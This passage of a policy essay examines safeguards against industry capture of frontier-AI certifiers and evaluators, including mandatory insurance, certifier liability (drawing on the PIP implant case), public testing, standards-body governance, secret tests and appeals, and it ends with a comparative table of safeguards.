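Suppose the law requires a policy that pays up to $2 billion. An insurer that estimates a 0.1% yearly chance of a full claim expects to pay an average of $2 million a year, and one that estimates 1% expects to pay $20 million. If the true figure is 1% and the insurer prices the policy for 0.1%, it loses money in the long run. A certifier that made the same mistake would already have collected its fee. The insurer can also charge less for a safer model, inspect the developer during the year and refuse to renew. Insurers sometimes pay for safety research too, as car insurers did for headlight design, according to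 a separate Institute for Law & AI article on how insurers reduce risk.

Insurance works as a safeguard only if developers are liable for the harm their models cause. A July 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make them strictly liable for catastrophes, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. It would apply only to companies that train or control frontier models, and a developer could not defend itself by saying the model acted on its own. Without a rule like this, an insurer might expect to win most cases in court and care little about how safe the model was.

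Pricing is the hardest problem for AI insurance. Car insurers see millions of accidents, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Cyber insurance began with a milder version of this problem. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that most companies kept attacks secret, so early policies mainly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. Even after insurers built up their own records, attackers kept changing their methods. Compulsory incident reports would help AI insurers as the breach laws helped cyber insurers, but small incidents may be of little use for estimating the chance of a disaster.

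A developer could also shop for an insurer. If five insurers estimate the same risk, the most optimistic one can offer the lowest premium and will tend to win the business. If the true risk is 1% a year, that insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, so its mistake could stay hidden. A government would have to supervise insurers' reserves to stop them from competing this way. Insurance regulators already do this, but here they would also need to judge the risk of frontier models.

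The largest losses would exceed any policy's limit. An insurer that owes at most $2 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $3 billion or $300 billion. A higher limit would give it reason to care about larger losses but tie up more capital, because insurers must hold larger reserves against volatile losses. Private insurers faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957, when they would cover only $60 million per US reactor. Congress added up to $500 million in government coverage and capped the industry's liability.

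Several proposals try to find the missing money elsewhere:

- Trout (2024) would have the government cover AI disasters directly and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. This removes the insurer, and with it the chance to shop for a lenient one, but an official would then set the price, and developers could lobby that official. Trout notes that the financial argument fails for existential risks, since no government would be left to pay.
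- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, and the developer pays them a regular return. If a defined disaster happens, the money covers the losses. A regulator could make such bonds a condition of a licence. The money would be there when needed, but somebody has to define the disaster and decide whether it has occurred.
- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) carried a proposal to make frontier developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. They might then insure each other, as many large US law firms do, and would have a reason to watch their competitors' safety. Developers know the risks better than an outside insurer. But incumbents who ran the scheme could set terms that kept newcomers out.

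Insurance would also require evaluators. An August 2026 article in Fortune supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that insurers can't yet cover catastrophic AI risk because they have no trusted outsider to assess it. Insurers would probably hire some of the same people who would otherwise work for certifiers. But an insurer would lose money if its evaluator were too lenient, which makes this arrangement better than having developers pay for their own evaluations.

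Legal scholars have long disputed whether insurance makes companies safer overall, because a company with cover may also take more risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers' reluctance to cover AI. It also gives an example of how powerful compulsory insurance can become. Nearly all major oil ports refuse ships without liability cover, so in 2012 the United States and its European allies could stop most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off their insurance. About a dozen mutual associations insure some 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. If a few insurers came to cover all frontier AI, a developer they refused would be in much the same position as one that failed a monopoly certifier's test.

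### Paying separately for criteria, tools and tests

SAFA's three founders would pay for its criteria and help write them. Nguyen and colleagues would not let industry fund the criteria, and would fund the rest of the work separately. AI companies could pay for shared test software and equipment that any evaluator could use, through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing a group like RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, with one like the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

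Separate funding addresses money's influence over the criteria. The pairing may also help with a subtler form of capture, in which evaluators with similar backgrounds overlook the same problems. Tying money to access would stop a developer from paying its share while refusing to show its models.

Shared tools can still bias a verdict, though, because test settings can determine the result. If the shared software came with a low default cap on tokens and busy evaluators left it unchanged, the industry would have influenced the verdict without changing the written criteria. The body that writes the criteria should therefore set those defaults, or at least approve them.

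Money from outside the industry is also scarce. Miles Brundage, lead author on the frontier audit proposal, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Fortune (2026) reported that by January AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff for two years. Its funders included Fathom, which campaigns for licensed certifiers, an AI insurance company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. This doesn't show that AVERI's advice is biased, but if a small institute can't easily avoid donors with an interest in its subject, a much larger standards body would struggle to.

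AI standards could be funded the way US accounting standards are. The private board that writes the accounting standards once relied on contributions from accounting firms and companies, but in 2002 Congress replaced these with a compulsory fee on listed companies. The money still comes from businesses that follow the standards, but no company can withhold it in protest at a new rule. A similar fee for AI would not meet the demand that no industry money pay for AI criteria, but it would remove most of a donor's leverage and could raise far more than charities are likely to give.

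Other proposals divide the work less strictly. Fathom compared plans from Anthropic and OpenAI with the Great American AI Act. All three would separate the developer from the tester, but OpenAI would let each developer hire its own auditor, who would not need a government licence. OpenAI would also have CAISI set only the audit method, whereas the other two would have it set the safety outcomes. Fathom has an interest in licensing, but it rightly objects that somebody must still decide how much danger is too much, even when auditors have a method for measuring it.

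### Making certifiers pay for mistakes

A certifier that could lose a lawsuit has a reason to resist a client that wants an easy pass. In the most instructive case, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. It had hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, the certifier that EU law required. When the scandal broke in 2010, PIP went bankrupt, so women with faulty implants sued TÜV.

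In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body certifying medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test implants or read the manufacturer's business records. However, it had to act if it saw signs that a product might not comply (Wery, 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*). Under the ruling, each country's law determines when a notified body that failed in its duties must compensate patients.

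German and French courts then reached opposite results. According to Langenbucher, Germany's top civil court found that TÜV had done what the law required and could rely on the documents PIP supplied. A French court ordered TÜV to pay compensation in 2013, but an appeals court overturned that order in 2015. About 1,700 women faced repaying their compensation until France's highest court reversed the appeals ruling in 2018, according to an AP report carried by Courthouse News.

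In February 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). The judges thought TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. That May, a Paris court also found TÜV negligent (Euronews, *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court*, 2021). France's highest court later confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, and Le Quotidien du Médecin described the rulings as settling TÜV's liability. The court was still deciding related cases in 2024, when it held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections that might have exposed the fraud (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

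The French rulings show that a court can identify a specific failure even when the product is technical, because comparing purchases with output takes no medical knowledge. An AI certifier could similarly compare a developer's computing bills with the training runs it declared. In response to the scandal, the EU now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits.

But a penalty that arrives after fourteen years is a weak deterrent. In the earlier bribery example, an immediate $25 million penalty was enough to make a small certifier refuse a $30 million bribe. At the same 10% yearly discount, $25 million paid in fourteen years is worth about $5.7 million today, so the certifier would take the bribe. Managers may also expect to have left by then.

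Langenbucher argues against holding AI certifiers strictly liable. Experts still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means, so without the kind of settled rules accountants work with, a court would struggle to tell a bad audit from a defensible one. A certifier often sees only part of the system and is rarely the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The threat of lawsuits might lead certifiers to demand excessive precautions, which small developers can least afford. The public also tends to read a certificate as approval of the whole product, even if the certifier checked only for bias.

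These arguments are weaker against liability for carelessness, since the certifier would have to pay only if it skipped a check that a competent certifier would have made. The EU's AI Act leaves even this form of liability to national law. It requires notified bodies to carry insurance, but Langenbucher thinks the cover is more likely to protect the developer that hired the certifier than an injured member of the public. The EU's new product liability rules cover software makers but not their certifiers, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025.

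Langenbucher would rely instead on rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Certifiers would publish their test methods, and the public would see a short certificate or score for each company. Independence rules would follow those for notified bodies, whose staff may not help design or market the systems they assess, or sell consulting services that could compromise their judgment. Each developer would also have a board committee, like the audit committee that deals with a company's accountants, so that an evaluator could raise a problem without going through the managers responsible for it. Publishing test methods would make it easier for outsiders to identify lenient certifiers, but it would also make it easier for developers to seek them out.

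### Testing by public bodies

A government agency that tests models itself has no client to please. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines when American regulators conduct audits themselves and when they leave them to private auditors. Its nine cases are aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids.

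One study of nine cases divides an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors. Across the nine cases, public bodies did more where an accident could hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking a company's claims was expensive, the information was sensitive, and the industry had few companies. Frontier AI meets all these conditions.

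Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could check management and security and run tests that need only a model's answers. Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff.

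The study describes how regulators divide the work but doesn't measure whether the arrangements prevent harm. It also relies on rough proxies. For example, it measures uncertainty partly by the length of ISO standards, and public concern by the number of Google News results. Aviation, its clearest example of public involvement, still had the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, despite the regulator's authority over Boeing.

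Stein and colleagues would have had a public agency do the work that requires the deepest access to developers, but practice since 2024 has moved in nearly the opposite direction. In 2026, the deepest access to a developer went to METR, a private nonprofit. The UK AI Security Institute has become one of the leading testers of frontier models, but neither it nor CAISI can require a developer to submit a model.

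An August 2026 framework by ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, would have the government test models and inspect developers' safety practices from the outset. Licensed private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research, giving officials information that they now get mostly when a developer chooses to share it.

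The effect of such a law would depend on the agency's budget. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another framework that requires CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under it, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. If three models arrived in the same month and CAISI had only two teams, the third could be released untested. A developer that disliked the tests could weaken them by lobbying against CAISI's funding, without influencing an evaluator. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public testers from a mix of taxes and industry fees, which would make them less dependent on a single yearly vote.

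Public testers can also come under political pressure. Officials might go easy on a company the president favours, or hard on one that has criticised the government. Publishing results and letting developers appeal to a court would limit this, but security agencies would want to keep some of the most important findings secret.

### Rules for the standards body itself

A standards body needs governance rules no matter who pays for it. A board with an independent majority can stop incumbents from outvoting everyone else. But independent members, like FINRA's public governors, may depend on the industry's experts to explain proposals. Giving them a budget to hire their own experts would cost little compared with the tests, and would make it harder for developers to control the board by controlling the information it receives.

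Movement between evaluators and developers creates another kind of influence. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods in both directions and mandatory disclosure of financial ties. There is good reason to worry about future jobs, since Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts gave more generous ratings to their future employers in the period before they moved. But a 2015 study of SEC lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who left for private law firms had mostly been tougher while in office, perhaps because toughness showed their skill.

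The ratings study may be more relevant to AI evaluation, because an evaluator usually hopes to work for a developer, while the SEC lawyers went to firms that defend companies against the SEC. However, a long waiting period, such as a two-year ban, would keep out some of the few qualified people when they are most needed. Nguyen and colleagues would recruit new evaluators by offering scholarships to people who commit to public service. A shorter ban on assessing a former employer would waste less talent because new recruits could still assess its competitors, but it would not remove a bias against those competitors.

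ISO and the European standards bodies sell many of their documents, which puts small companies and campaigners at a disadvantage because they can't criticise a standard they can't read. Free publication would help both groups, but it would take away sales income and could leave a standards body more dependent on its largest members. A government that wants open standards should therefore be ready to replace that income.

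Tests may need to stay secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match a popular public benchmark. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, though the leading models showed little sign of it. But outsiders cannot check whether a secret test is fair, and a leak to one developer does more damage when its competitors have never seen the questions. A standards body can publish its method with a few sample questions, let a small independent panel inspect the rest, and release old questions once it stops using them. Tests for biological weapons would have to stay secret even after they are retired.

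A start-up that fails a test needs a way to appeal. Hydrolevel's complaint went to a subcommittee chaired by an executive of its main competitor. An appeals panel should exclude the complainant's competitors and anyone who took part in the original decision, and it should be able to review whether a criterion is justified as well as whether the staff followed procedure. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions. A large developer could use appeals and corrections to delay bad news, so both need short deadlines.

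Finally, criteria can have expiry dates. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is too slow for a cyber test that new models can saturate within months. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. If the same principle applied to criteria, an expensive requirement that protects incumbents would disappear unless somebody justified it again. But developers could block the renewal of a rule they disliked, and a slow committee might leave a gap with no rule. An old criterion could therefore stay in force for a fixed period after its expiry date, say six months, while an independent authority decided whether to renew it.

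### Gaps and conflicts between safeguards

No single safeguard covers every route of capture, and some conflict with each other. Random assignment and spot checks need several qualified evaluators, but waiting periods and heavy liability reduce the number available. Frequent revision keeps tests useful, but repeated assessments cost a small developer a larger share of its income than a large one. Safeguards are weakest against capture through a shared outlook among evaluators, because rules on fees and employment can't prevent it. Using evaluators from different professions and publishing their disagreements can partly remedy this.

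| Safeguard | Route of capture it blocks | Main gap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled pay and spot checks | Fees and repeat business | A developer can court every evaluator when there are few | May send the wrong specialist |
| Mandatory insurance | Rewards for leniency | Nobody can price rare catastrophes well, and policies have limits | Insurers can become gatekeepers themselves |
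| Separate funding for criteria | Developers' money behind the definition of "safe" | Industry-funded tools can still affect results | Neutral money is scarce |
| Liability for careless certifiers | Rewards for leniency | Courts are slow and AI standards vague | Fewer organisations may be willing to certify |
| Public testing | Fees and the developer's choice of evaluator | Small budgets and political pressure | Security secrecy against public scrutiny |
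| Independent board majority | Incumbents' votes | Public members may rely on industry's information | Slower decisions |
| Waiting periods between jobs | Job offers and loyalty to a former employer | Shared outlook remains | Shrinks a small pool of evaluators |
| Free access to standards | Control of information | Readers still have no vote | Loss of sales income can increase dependence on members |
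| Held-out tests | Advance knowledge of the questions | Leaks, and bias that outsiders can't see | Secrecy of tests against public scrutiny |
| Independent appeals | Rules or rulings that exclude a competitor | Small companies may not be able to afford one | Large developers can use appeals to delay findings |
| Expiry dates for criteria | Old requirements that protect incumbents | Developers can block renewal | Repeated assessments burden small developers |
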